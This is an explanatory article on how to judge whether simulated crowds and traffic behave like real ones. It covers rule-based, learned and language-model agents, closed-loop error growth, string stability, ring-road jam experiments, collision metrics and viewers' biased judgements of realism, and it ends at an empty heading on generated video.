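# Judging whether simulated crowds and traffic behave like real ones

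## Simulated crowds and traffic, and what is asked of them

A crowd or traffic simulation is a computer program that moves many artificial pedestrians or vehicles through a mapped space, such as a station hall or a stretch of motorway, and records where they go. Engineers use these simulations to estimate how long a stadium takes to empty, whether an extra lane would shorten a queue, or how a self-driving car copes with other drivers, when testing with real people would be slow, costly or dangerous. The estimates are useful only if the simulated crowd or traffic behaves like the real thing. This is hard to judge because queues, jams and crushes arise from interactions between many individuals, not from explicit instructions in the program.

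Some models treat traffic as a fluid and calculate only bulk quantities. Microscopic models, the subject here, follow every individual. Each simulated person or vehicle is called an agent and chooses its own movement.

### The simulation loop

A microscopic simulation starts from a map and the position and velocity of every agent. Each agent observes its surroundings and chooses a movement. The program then applies all the movements to the scene, advances the clock by a fraction of a second and repeats the process. One run from a given starting state is called a rollout. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules of a public competition run by the self-driving-car company Waymo. Each rollout in the competition lasts eight seconds, with ten steps per second and up to 128 agents.

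Those rules require a closed loop, in which agents react at each step to what the simulation has produced so far. They exclude open-loop programs, which compute all future positions at once from the recorded history. Suppose a simulated driver brakes at the third second. In a closed loop the driver behind slows down, but an open-loop program has already fixed that driver's path, so the car may drive straight through the one in front. An open-loop model also never has to compute its next step from positions it got wrong earlier, which makes it look better than it is.

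Models differ mainly in how an agent gets from what it observes to what it does. There are three broad families.

### Hand-written rules

The best-known pedestrian rule is the social force model. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that people walk as if forces acted on them. The "force" measures a motive to speed up, slow down or turn; nobody is pushing. Five years later Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, added real bodily contact, for crowds dense enough that people do push. Their equation for pedestrian $i$ is

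$$m_i \frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = m_i\,\frac{v_i^0\,\mathbf{e}_i^0 - \mathbf{v}_i}{\tau_i} + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{f}_{ij} + \sum_{W}\mathbf{f}_{iW}$$

On the left is the person's mass $m_i$ times the rate at which the velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes with time $t$. The first term on the right pulls the person back towards the speed $v_i^0$ and direction $\mathbf{e}_i^0$ they want, over a characteristic time $\tau_i$. The sums add a force $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ from every other pedestrian $j$ and a force $\mathbf{f}_{iW}$ from every wall $W$. The force between two people is

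$$\mathbf{f}_{ij} = \left[A_i\,e^{h_{ij}/B_i} + k\,g(h_{ij})\right]\mathbf{n}_{ij} + \kappa\,g(h_{ij})\,\Delta v_{ji}^{t}\,\mathbf{t}_{ij}$$

$h_{ij}$ is the sum of the two body radii minus the distance between the two centres, so it is negative while there is a gap between the bodies and positive once they overlap. $A_i$ sets how strongly person $i$ tries to keep away from others, and $B_i$ sets the distance over which this effect fades. The vector $\mathbf{n}_{ij}$ points from $j$ to $i$. The function $g$ is zero until the bodies touch and equals their overlap afterwards. The two contact forces act only when $g$ is above zero. They depend on $k$, the stiffness of a squeezed body, and $\kappa$, the friction between bodies that slide past each other with speed difference $\Delta v_{ji}^{t}$ along the sideways direction $\mathbf{t}_{ij}$. The forces from walls have the same form.

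Helbing and colleagues used a mass of 80 kg, $\tau_i$ = 0.5 s, $A_i$ = 2,000 newtons and $B_i$ = 8 cm. With these values, someone standing still who wants to walk at 1 m/s gets a forward push of 160 newtons, and repulsion from a motionless person directly ahead cancels that push at a gap of about 20 cm. The contact constants are much larger, with $k$ = 120,000 kg/s² and $\kappa$ = 240,000 kg/(m·s).

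For cars the standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented in 2000. It describes a driver following another in a single lane:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

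The driver's speed is $v$, their desired speed is $v_0$, and their maximum acceleration is $a$. The exponent $\delta$ controls how the acceleration decreases as $v$ nears $v_0$. The braking term compares the actual bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ with a desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of the space $s_0$ kept when standing still, the distance covered in a safe time headway $T$, and an extra margin that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The parameter $b$ is a comfortable deceleration. The original formula for the desired gap has one more term, which Treiber and colleagues set to zero.

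Their typical values are $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.6 s, $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s², $\delta$ = 4 and $s_0$ = 2 m. With these values, a driver at 72 km/h behind a car at the same speed has a desired gap of 34 m. If the car ahead is 18 km/h slower, the desired gap rises to about 79 m and the driver brakes early.

### Learned models

A learned model replaces the formula with a neural network, usually trained by imitation. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and training adjusts the network until its choices differ as little as possible from the recorded ones (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). The method is also used for pedestrians. Minartz, Hendriks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding complex crowd dynamics with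 generative neural simulators*, built a pedestrian model from 55 hours of overhead tracking on a platform at Eindhoven station. Their network gives a range of likely accelerations for each walker, and the simulator draws one at random. Researchers call a learned agent a sim agent when it serves as traffic around a self-driving car under test.

In self-play, copies of one network start out driving badly and learn from rewards and penalties as they drive among each other, without recordings of human driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, placed 32 agents at a time on small sections of a map of Tartu, Estonia. Ten times a second, each agent receives data on up to 63 nearby objects and 200 pieces of road, then picks a steering angle and an acceleration. It is rewarded for reaching waypoints and penalized for colliding, leaving the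 road or crossing a red light. Randomly weighting most of these rewards and penalties produces both cautious and reckless drivers.

The agents learn whatever behaviour is rewarded. Sisask and colleagues modelled a red light as a line across the incoming lane only, and some agents went round it through the oncoming lane. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that rewarding only safe arrival may produce cars that travel in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They added a penalty for straying from a small imitation model. When that model was trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the share of test runs in which the agent was at fault in a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%; a pure imitation model trained on 52 days of driving reached 1.6%. The other vehicles in this test were replayed recordings, which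 cannot react, so the figures measure how well an agent fits in with what people did, not how people would have responded to it.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model trained on recordings as the anchor instead, while *SHRED* (2026) extends self-play without demonstrations to several kinds of road user. Because pure self-play, unlike imitation, involves no training on human behaviour, researchers have to check whether the resulting traffic resembles human traffic at all.

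### Language-model agents

A language model reads and writes text, so the program must describe the scene in words and convert the reply into movement. Amano and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Distilling Aggregate Mobility Statistics into a Language Model Policy*, simulated crowds leaving a Japanese baseball stadium. The model receives a persona (in one example, a retired spectator with a daughter and two grandchildren) and a situation (19:46, the game has ended). It writes a short rationale, which the simulator discards, and one action: go to a named place, wait, or leave the area. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written rules, moves the agent and calls the model again when the agent arrives or finishes waiting.

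In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), each agent queries the language model about every three seconds. The prompt lists the agent's personality scores, current mood and six recent events, and describes the neighbours it can see and hear and how much the crowd is holding it back. The reply sets a new mood, a facial expression, a gesture, a call, a speed multiplier, the personal space the agent tries to keep, and an intention such as halting or following. A conventional simulator again handles the steering.

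Adrian, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics*, divide pedestrian behaviour into strategic choices (where to go), tactical ones (which route) and operational ones (the next step). Language models are mostly used for the strategic and tactical choices, while older rules still determine the steps. If lanes form in such a crowd, the walking rules are probably much of the reason. In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026), which simulates a plaza with a moving threat, agents that knew of a usable exit escaped in 89.5% of cases and the rest in 1.05%. These rates describe the simulated people and don't by themselves measure how real people would fare.

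### Measuring and checking

Density is the number of people per square metre, or of vehicles per kilometre of lane. Flow is the number passing a line per unit of time. In steady traffic, flow equals density times mean speed, so 20 cars per kilometre at 100 km/h make 2,000 cars per hour. Adrian and colleagues list several ways to measure density in a crowd, from counting heads in a marked area to assigning each person the floor closer to them than to anyone else. These methods can give different results when only a few people are present.

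Time-to-collision is the time until two agents would touch if both kept their present velocity. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m behind one travelling at 15 m/s, the time-to-collision is six seconds. If the car in front is as fast or faster, the two would never touch, so time-to-collision has no finite value.

Verification, calibration and validation are different parts of checking a model. Verification means checking that the program does what its developers intended, for example that a lone car on an empty road settles at its desired speed. Calibration means adjusting the parameters until the output fits chosen data. Validation means comparing the model with data that was not used to build or adjust it. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration*, part of the Texas transport department's guidance on traffic models, distinguishes calibration from validation in the same way.

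The social force model shows why fitting a model should be kept separate from testing it. Helbing and colleagues chose the parameters $A_i$ and $B_i$ partly so that 0.73 people per second would pass through a door one metre wide, the rate measured in calm crowds. When the model reproduces that rate, it therefore confirms only that the parameters were adjusted correctly. Helbing and colleagues were interested in escape from danger, but reported that they could find no suitable data to test the model for that case.

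### One agent, two agents, many

A simulation can be realistic at the level of the single agent, the pair or the group. For a single agent in a corridor, an obvious check is free walking speed. Helbing and Molnár gave their pedestrians desired speeds averaging 1.34 m/s, and Minartz and colleagues found that this was also the most common speed on the Eindhoven platform. For a pair, one can measure how two people dodge each other. Walkers who start on a head-on course are about 75 cm apart sideways when they pass. At group level, two opposing streams sort themselves into lanes. Helbing and Molnár's simulation produced four lanes in a walkway 10 m wide, without any rule about lanes.

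On a motorway, the single-agent question might be how hard a driver accelerates on an open road. Treiber and colleagues calculate that one early formula gives an unrealistic value of about 30 m/s², roughly three times the acceleration of a falling stone. The pair question concerns the gap a driver keeps and how they brake when closing in. The group question concerns stop-and-go waves, which are bands of slow traffic that travel backwards through the line of vehicles at about 15 km/h, and the drop in capacity, typically around 20%, once traffic has broken down.

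### Realistic for what?

Few users need a simulation to get all of this right. Someone sizing an exit wants to know how many people per second can get through a door of a given width, and what happens when they hurry. In the simulations by Helbing and colleagues, people left a room smoothly at normal walking speeds, but when their desired speed exceeded 1.5 m/s, they jammed in arches at the door and the room emptied more slowly. That result depends on friction between bodies, which plays no part in a quiet corridor, so a model could match every pedestrian in a shopping street and still be useless for sizing an exit. The designer also needs to know what causes crushes. Adrian and colleagues trace them largely to overcrowding and failures of crowd management, and object that news reports wrongly blame "mass panic".

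For road planning, US federal guidance suggests checking at least one measure of travel time or speed and one of how much traffic a bottleneck lets through or how long it lasts, according to the National Academies' review of American practice, *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025). The guidance itself, Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), emphasizes how bottlenecks form and dissolve. The simulated drivers can be quite crude for this purpose. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the broad course of several traffic breakdowns on German motorways with identical cars that never changed lanes, varying only the time headway $T$.

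Even within planning, the right measure depends on the question. When Amano and Yamaguchi compared simulated and recorded crowds cell by cell on a map, a hand-written rule, a policy of uniform choice and a language model all had correlations near 0.75. They differed in what share of the crowd went to the stations, to the shopping centre or elsewhere, which is what a railway company would want to know.

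Testing a self-driving car depends on how the few vehicles around it respond over the next few seconds. Replaying recorded traffic is easy, but the recorded drivers hold their course whatever the car under test does. Montali and colleagues note that this makes them look far more aggressive than real drivers. Benchmarks such as nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), therefore also offer traffic that reacts, driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, which works well for motorway jams. Montali and colleagues find that kind of traffic too accommodating, and a car that cuts in aggressively could pass a test against it. They want simulated agents to match the full range of human behaviour.

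How well a simulator performs can also depend on the length of the run. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, scored SUMO on the Waymo challenge's realism meta-metric, a weighted average of how likely the recorded behaviour is under the simulation. SUMO reached 0.653 with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. The best learned simulators have up to ten million and are more realistic over eight seconds. Over sixty seconds, however, the learned simulators that Liang tested began to produce collisions, wrong-lane driving and off-road driving, while SUMO remained stable.

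## Why believable individuals can add up to an unrealistic crowd

A model that is accurate for single agents can still produce unrealistic group behavior, because agents' choices depend on one another, errors build up as the simulation runs, and small disturbances can grow as they pass from agent to agent.

### Right one by one, wrong together

The usual score for a predicted path is its displacement error, the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) defines two versions. The final displacement error is the distance at the last time step. The average displacement error is the mean distance over all steps, which for $N$ people and $T$ steps is

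$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i(t)-\mathbf{x}_i(t)\right\rVert$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i(t)$ is the predicted position of person $i$ and $\mathbf{x}_i(t)$ the recorded one. Every term in this sum concerns one person. No term compares two people, so the score does not depend on whether their predicted paths fit together.

Suppose that when two people walk towards each other in a corridor, recordings show both stepping to their own right in half of the encounters and both stepping to their own left in the other half, so they always get past. In a model where each walker steps right or left with equal probability, regardless of what the other does, each simulated walker matches the recordings perfectly. But in half of the simulated encounters, both walkers move to the same side of the corridor and still block each other.

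Correlation between people's choices also affects how often extreme totals occur. Suppose 100 people leave a hall that has two exits, and each person uses exit A half the time. If they all choose independently, the chance that 70 or more use exit A is about 0.004%. If they leave in ten groups of ten that stay together, and each group chooses independently of the others, the chance is about 17%. If the real crowd moves in such groups, an engineer who models individuals as independent would ignore a load on the exit that occurs about one evening in six.

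Some scoring rules can miss this problem because they score each person separately. Many forecasting models produce several possible futures, because people are hard to predict. In the standard pedestrian test, as *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) describes it, a model gets 3.2 seconds of history and produces 20 possible futures for the next 4.8 seconds. The test then scores each person using the future that predicted that person's path best. One walker's best path may come from the third future and a neighbour's from the seventeenth. Ten walkers' paths can be combined in $20^{10}$ ways, about ten trillion, but the model produced only 20 of these combinations as whole scenes. The joint versions of the two errors use the same future for everyone. For vehicles, *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) shows cases in which paths picked separately collide and jointly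 predicted paths do not.

### Mistakes that build up

A model trained by behaviour cloning learns only from recorded situations. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, writes the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p_\theta\!\left(\mathbf{s}_{t+1}\mid\mathcal{H}_t\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the recorded history up to step $t$, $\mathbf{s}_{t+1}$ is the recorded next state, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recordings. In a closed-loop rollout, the model instead draws its next state from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat{\mathcal{H}}_t)$, where $\hat{\mathcal{H}}_t$ contains the states it has generated itself. People rarely drive with two wheels on the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from there,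 and a simulated car that drifts onto the kerb has had almost no training for it. Researchers call this mismatch between recorded and generated histories covariate shift.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 steps while its surroundings are familiar, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over the 80 steps of a Waymo rollout, an open-loop test would find an average of 0.08 wrong steps per agent. In closed loop, the average is about 3.2, or 40 times as many. Even then, 92% of agents finish without a mistake, but if a rollout has 128 agents that err independently, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 28,000. This is a pessimistic case because real models often recover, but the number of agents matters even for a model that recovers well.

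Neighbouring cars make the problem worse. Rahmani and colleagues describe a common way to simulate traffic, which is to train a model of one driver, treating everyone else as part of the surroundings, and then copy it into many cars. The surrounding cars in training have human drivers, who mostly behave sensibly, but in the simulation they are copies of the model. When one copy brakes for no reason, the copy behind it faces a situation that may also be missing from the recordings.

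DAgger, an early remedy, has an expert give the right action for the unfamiliar states a model reaches. *ForSim* (2026) points out that this takes too many resources when there are many agents. Newer methods train a model on its own rollouts. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares the drifted predictions with what the recorded driver did next. This teaches the model to return to the recorded path, but the recording cannot show what that driver would have done from the drifted position or how the neighbours would have reacted.

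### How a small disturbance grows

Even without mistakes of this kind, a slight error in how strongly agents react to each other can change the behaviour of the whole group. Suppose a driver briefly slows down by 0.1 m/s, and each driver behind slows down 1.02 times as much as the one ahead. The 200th driver behind then slows down by $0.1\times1.02^{200}$, or about 5 m/s, enough to bring slow city traffic almost to a halt. If the factor is 0.98, that driver slows down by only 2 mm/s. A line of cars is called string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel back along it. According to *On the equivalence between continuum and car-following models of traffic flow* (2015), this happens exactly when each car's speed oscillates less than that of the car ahead at every frequency.

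The optimal-velocity model is simple enough to work this out by hand. Each driver has a desired speed $V(s)$ that depends on the gap $s$ to the car in front, and corrects any difference from it at a response rate $r$:

$$\frac{dv_n}{dt}=r\left[V(s_n)-v_n\right]$$

Start with a line of cars at equal speeds and gaps, then let the speed of car $n-1$ oscillate slightly with angular frequency $\omega$. The gap behind it changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two cars' speeds. Each extra metre of gap raises the desired speed of driver $n$ by the slope $V'$. Putting these two facts into the equation gives the ratio of the amplitudes $u_n$ and $u_{n-1}$:

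$$\left|\frac{u_n}{u_{n-1}}\right|^2=\frac{(rV')^2}{(rV')^2+\omega^2\left(\omega^2+r^2-2rV'\right)}$$

The ratio is below one when the last bracket is positive, which holds at every frequency if $V'\le r/2$. If the slope $V'$ exceeds half the response rate $r$, the bracket is negative for slow oscillations, and these grow from car to car. Intuitively, they grow because the gap keeps closing while a driver who responds late is still slowing down, so that driver ends up going slower than the car ahead did.

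*On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) derives the same threshold for cars on a closed ring. It also explains why jams without a visible cause are typical of medium densities. $V'$ is small on an empty road or in a nearly stationary queue, because drivers there hardly change speed when the gap changes by a metre.

Two versions of the model both have a response rate of 1 per second, but the slope is 0.46 per second in the first, just below the threshold of 0.5, and 0.67 in the second. For an oscillation that repeats every 25 seconds, the formula gives factors of 0.98 and 1.02, so the first version smooths traffic out and the second produces the fifty-fold growth of the example above. If the slope for real drivers were 0.565, halfway between the two, both versions would get the acceleration wrong by the same amount, 0.105 m/s², when a gap is one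 metre larger or smaller than usual. After a step of a tenth of a second, each would be off by 1 cm/s in speed and half a millimetre in position.

Ranking by one-step error would therefore rate the two versions equally, although real drivers with that slope amplify disturbances and only one version does. Measurement noise easily hides such differences. In one of the best car-following experiments, the satellite receivers were accurate to about 1 km/h, or 28 cm/s. A careful fit to enough data could still recover the slope, but a small average error does not show that it has.

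Other models have different thresholds, and *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) gives a general condition that covers many of them. If drivers also react to the difference in speed with the car ahead, at a rate $\lambda$, the optimal-velocity threshold rises from $r/2$ to $r/2+\lambda$, which makes traffic more stable. One model in the paper is stable for all parameter values, so a small disturbance would not grow in it however it was fitted.

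A constant factor per car is only an approximation. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) had 25 cars follow one another along a road in Hefei, China, while the first driver held a set speed. The speed fluctuations grew towards the back of the line, and at the higher speeds the rear cars' speeds varied by more than 20 km/h. But at those speeds the growth levelled off from car to car, while four standard models, including the optimal-velocity model and the Intelligent Driver Model, predicted an ever steeper rise. One driver held about 25 km/h while the gap to the next car went from 15 m to more than 30 m, which doesn't fit the idea that each gap has one desired speed. When Jiang and colleagues made the time headway in the Intelligent Driver Model jump at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, the growth in that model levelled off too.

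### Jams on a ring road

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment with real drivers on a flat circular road with no bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a 230 m ring, evenly spaced and moving at the same speed. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) gives detailed data on how the traffic broke down. After roughly ten minutes of smooth driving, a jam formed by itself and travelled backwards round the ring at about the speed of jams on a motorway.

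An experiment at a single density cannot show the density at which smooth traffic breaks down. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) therefore varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 on a 314 m ring inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. Fifty-two students took turns driving identical small cars, with instructions to drive safely in their own way and aim for 30 km/h. A laser scanner in the middle measured every car's position five times a second, to within 16 cm.

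Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars, but jams formed with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards through the traffic at about 20 km/h. With 34 cars, clusters of slow cars formed and dissolved. Tadaki and colleagues put the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, and Sugiyama's ring was above it, at 96. Each car had less than a metre and a half more road with 25 cars than with 28, so a model that gets drivers' preferred distances slightly wrong can predict smooth flow where real traffic would jam, or the reverse.

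The result also depended on who was driving and how they drove. On the first day, speed fluctuations did not increase with density, even with 40 cars on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to very cautious driving and excluded that day's sessions, apart from the warm-up runs. The critical density therefore applies to drivers who try to keep up their speed. This would be expected from the stability condition, since caution changes both the slope and the response rate, but the researchers excluded the sessions after seeing the data.

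The same recordings show why the speeds of individual cars are not enough to identify a jam. Tadaki (2016), in *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows*, measured how the speeds of cars at different places in the line vary together. In smooth traffic the correlation disappears within one or two cars. In stop-and-go traffic it extends round the whole ring, with neighbouring cars slow together while cars on the opposite side are fast. In one session with 28 cars, a plot of all the paths looked like smooth traffic and the speeds clustered tightly around one value, but the correlations revealed several weak jams. A simulator that matched only the distribution of speeds could fail to reproduce these jams.

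Models of individual drivers can pass this test. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) fitted a driver model to the 22 people on Sugiyama's ring, then simulated the Nagoya ring, changing mainly the number of cars. Lasting waves appeared with 27 or more cars, close to the experimental threshold. The researchers had slightly adjusted the perceived collision risk and the noise to prevent crashes in long runs. They also started each run by making one car brake; without this, the threshold was 28. The change from smooth to jammed traffic was sharper than in the experiment. The drivers on Sugiyama's ring had been through a jam, so the model's training data included situations that recordings of smooth traffic lack.

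Small ring tracks have tight bends and low speeds, so results from them may not apply to motorways. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by creating a virtual ring on a real road. The automated car at the front reacts, by radio, to the last human-driven car as if that car were ahead of it. They found that at highway speeds, the same conditions can produce either smooth flow or a jam. A single simulated run, whether it stays smooth or jams, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is realistic.

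### Low error and many collisions in dense crowds

Pedestrian research provides a direct example of a model that scores well on individuals but reproduces group behaviour poorly. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux, 2023) compared hand-written models with two LSTMs, a type of neural network common at the time that processes a path step by step. The plain LSTM used only a person's own past path, while Social-LSTM also used nearby walkers. The test scenes ranged from quiet streets to laboratory corridors where two streams of people met at average densities of up to three people per square metre.

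The networks had lower displacement errors than the social force model in nearly every scene, including dense ones. But in dense scenes they predicted far more collisions than the hand-written models did. The social force model's collision rate was the closest to that of the recorded people. In ORCA, another hand-written model, each walker considers the velocities that avoid a collision and picks the one closest to its preferred velocity. ORCA produced no collisions, but above two people per square metre its walkers tended to freeze and its displacement errors became very large. Surprisingly, the plain network had lower displacement errors and fewer collisions in dense scenes than the network with information about neighbours.

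The networks' training helps explain the collisions. Korbmacher and colleagues trained them to minimize the squared distance from the recorded path. Suppose a walker dodges an oncoming one by moving 0.4 m to the left half the time and 0.4 m to the right the other half. Predicting straight ahead gives a squared error of 0.16 m² every time. Predicting left is exactly right half the time and 0.8 m off the other half, so its squared error averages 0.32 m². Training therefore favours predicting straight ahead, even though nobody walks that way. If the network predicts it for both walkers, they collide.

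Korbmacher and colleagues then added a penalty for short times-to-collision to the training of Social-LSTM. This halved the collisions in low-density scenes without increasing the displacement error. In dense scenes, it removed about a fifth of the collisions and slightly reduced the error.

A fixed body size limits what such a penalty can achieve. The usual rule treats each person as a disc with a radius of 0.2 m and counts a collision when two centres are less than 0.4 m apart, but people in a tight crowd stand closer than that. In *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025) use a smaller radius for denser crowds. During training, they set it to half the average distance between recorded pairs of people less than 0.4 m apart. In one scene the radius was 0.163 m. Their data are the paths of people at the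 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, and the model uses 3 seconds of each path to predict the next 4.

The table gives collision rates and average displacement errors for separately trained models at each density.

| Crowd density | Social-LSTM | With time-to-collision penalty | With adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.6%, 0.50 m | 37.5%, 0.47 m | 22.9%, 0.46 m |
| Medium | 29.2%, 0.35 m | 20.6%, 0.31 m | 12.3%, 0.32 m |
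| High | 33.8%, 0.24 m | 19.3%, 0.25 m | 25.5%, 0.24 m |
| Very high | 51.3%, 0.26 m | 38.7%, 0.32 m | 47.4%, 0.24 m |

The adaptive radius lowered both figures at every density, but in the densest crowds nearly half of the predicted paths still involved a collision. The older penalty prevented more collisions there but made the predicted paths less accurate.

It is hard to say how many of these collisions are unrealistic. Alia and colleagues calculated the rates in the table with a fixed radius of 0.2 m, although they argue that this radius creates false collisions in dense crowds. The table also has no rate for the recorded people. In Korbmacher and colleagues' dense scenes, the recorded people almost never collided when the radius was 0.1 m but very often did when it was 0.2 m. *Joint Metrics Matter* uses 0.1 m, so collision rates from different papers may not be comparable.

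Collision rates have other problems besides the choice of radius. They treat people as discs, although a human body is wider than it is deep. A brush of shoulders counts as much as a head-on crash, and friends who walk close together can also count as colliding. The formula in Korbmacher and colleagues' paper marks a whole scene as a collision if any two people overlap, so the rate tends to rise with the number of people present. Alia and colleagues instead count the share of individual paths that involve a collision. As an alternative to the collision rate, Korbmacher and colleagues average each person's shortest time-to-collision, with an arbitrary upper limit of 12 seconds. This measure depends much less on the chosen radius, and the hand-written models still did better than the networks on it.

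## Judging by eye

When collision rates are this hard to interpret, a developer may prefer to watch the simulation. A model that looks right to a human observer has face validity. *A Turing test for collective motion* (Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter, 2015), a study of fish schools, describes how modellers routinely run the program and compare its output by eye with real movement. Watching takes minutes and needs no recordings, and the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand what to measure.

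Judging by eye helps most with errors that nobody expected. Suppose that in a simulated hall with 500 people, one person walks through a wall and another keeps reversing direction on the spot. The average speed and density hardly change, but anyone who looks at either person knows something is wrong with the program. Face validity is therefore useful for verification, where the aim is to find bugs.

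However, viewers can miss even plain errors. According to *Imperceptible relaxation of collision avoidance constraints in virtual crowds*, entertainment software can switch off collision avoidance in distant parts of a crowd without viewers noticing, which saves computing time. The paper tests how camera angle, distance, crowd density and the amount of overlap affect whether viewers see the collisions. Lemonari, Charalambous and Chrysanthou (2026), in *Trajeform*, warn that viewers' judgements of virtual crowds also depend heavily on body animation, clothing, surroundings and the viewers' own experience. Viewers can also miss a weak traffic jam, as in the session on the Nagoya ring where a plot of the cars' paths looked like smooth driving.

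Researchers nevertheless use viewers' impressions as evidence that a model is realistic. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to compare videos from two crowd generators and answer questions such as "Which video shows a more realistic crowd?" *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) had viewers watch 40 scenes from four methods and rate their quality, naturalness and smoothness. Viewers in both studies favored the researchers' own method. But they were comparing simulators with one another, so their answers are evidence of realism only if they know what real crowds look like.

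### Real crowds that look fake

In *A Turing test for crowds*, Webster and Amos (2020) tested whether people know how real crowds behave. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes for intelligent if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Webster and Amos distinguish a simulation's accuracy (how closely it fits observed data) from its believability (whether people find its behaviour plausible).

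Their real crowds came from a public dataset of about 299,000 pedestrians' paths, recorded by a camera 23 m above the floor of a hall at the University of Edinburgh. They picked six one-minute clips with 104 to 194 people each. For each clip, they ran the social force model with the same number of people and the same pattern of entry times, entrances and exits. They drew both crowds from above as identical discs with arrows, so viewers could judge only the movement.

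Webster and Amos used two measures to check that the crowds matched. One was the average distance from each person to the nearest other person. The other, polarization, measures how far people are heading the same way:

$$\varphi=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{i\theta_j}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the frame, $\theta_j$ is the heading of person $j$, and $i$ is the imaginary unit. Polarization is 1 if everyone heads in the same direction and 0 if the headings cancel out. The simulated crowds came close on both measures, with polarization about 2% too low. But both measures describe one frame at a time, so neither captures how a person's movement changes from one moment to the next.

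In the first trial, 384 students watched six pairs of 30-second clips, side by side, and picked the real crowd in each pair. Guessing would give an average of 3 correct answers, but the students averaged 1.6. If they had all guessed, about six students would have got every pair wrong and another six every pair right. Instead, 140 got every pair wrong and 14 got every pair right. These 154 students could tell the two kinds of crowd apart in every pair, but ten out of eleven mistook the simulation for the real crowd.

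A second group of 156 students saw the same clips one at a time and labelled each as real or simulated. They averaged 4.47 correct answers out of 12, again fewer than the 6 that guessing would give.

The students' comments suggest why. Seventy-two of them mentioned quick or random changes of movement. Many took these as a sign of simulation, but it was the real people who moved like that. Twenty-two mentioned avoidance, and many assumed that real people keep their distance from each other. But people in the hall often came close together, while the social force model pushes agents apart. One student wrote that real crowds don't stand around, although only the recordings contained standing groups.

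Some of this may be specific to the experiment. Most participants studied computing or engineering, and Webster and Amos speculate that video games had shaped their expectations. Some of the sudden turns may also have been tracking errors, which made people's headings flick back and forth. Webster and Amos added similar flicks to the simulation, but had to judge the right amount by eye.

If the result holds more widely, judgement by eye is biased as well as imprecise. The students preferred the simulation in 73% of the comparisons, so a larger panel would not have corrected the error. A developer who adjusts a model until it looks right may make it less realistic by removing hesitations and standing groups. People standing in a hall get in the way of others, so a model that leaves them out may overestimate how many people can get through, which could affect engineering decisions. The viewers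 of *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* counted smoothness as a merit, but in the Edinburgh clips smooth movement was typical of the simulation.

Clients may push developers the same way. *Identification of Lifelike Characteristics of Human Crowds Through a Classification Task* (Webster and Amos, 2021) cites research suggesting that decision-makers distrust crowd simulations partly because the paths look unnatural. A client who shares the students' expectations would trust the smoother model more.

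### Generated video

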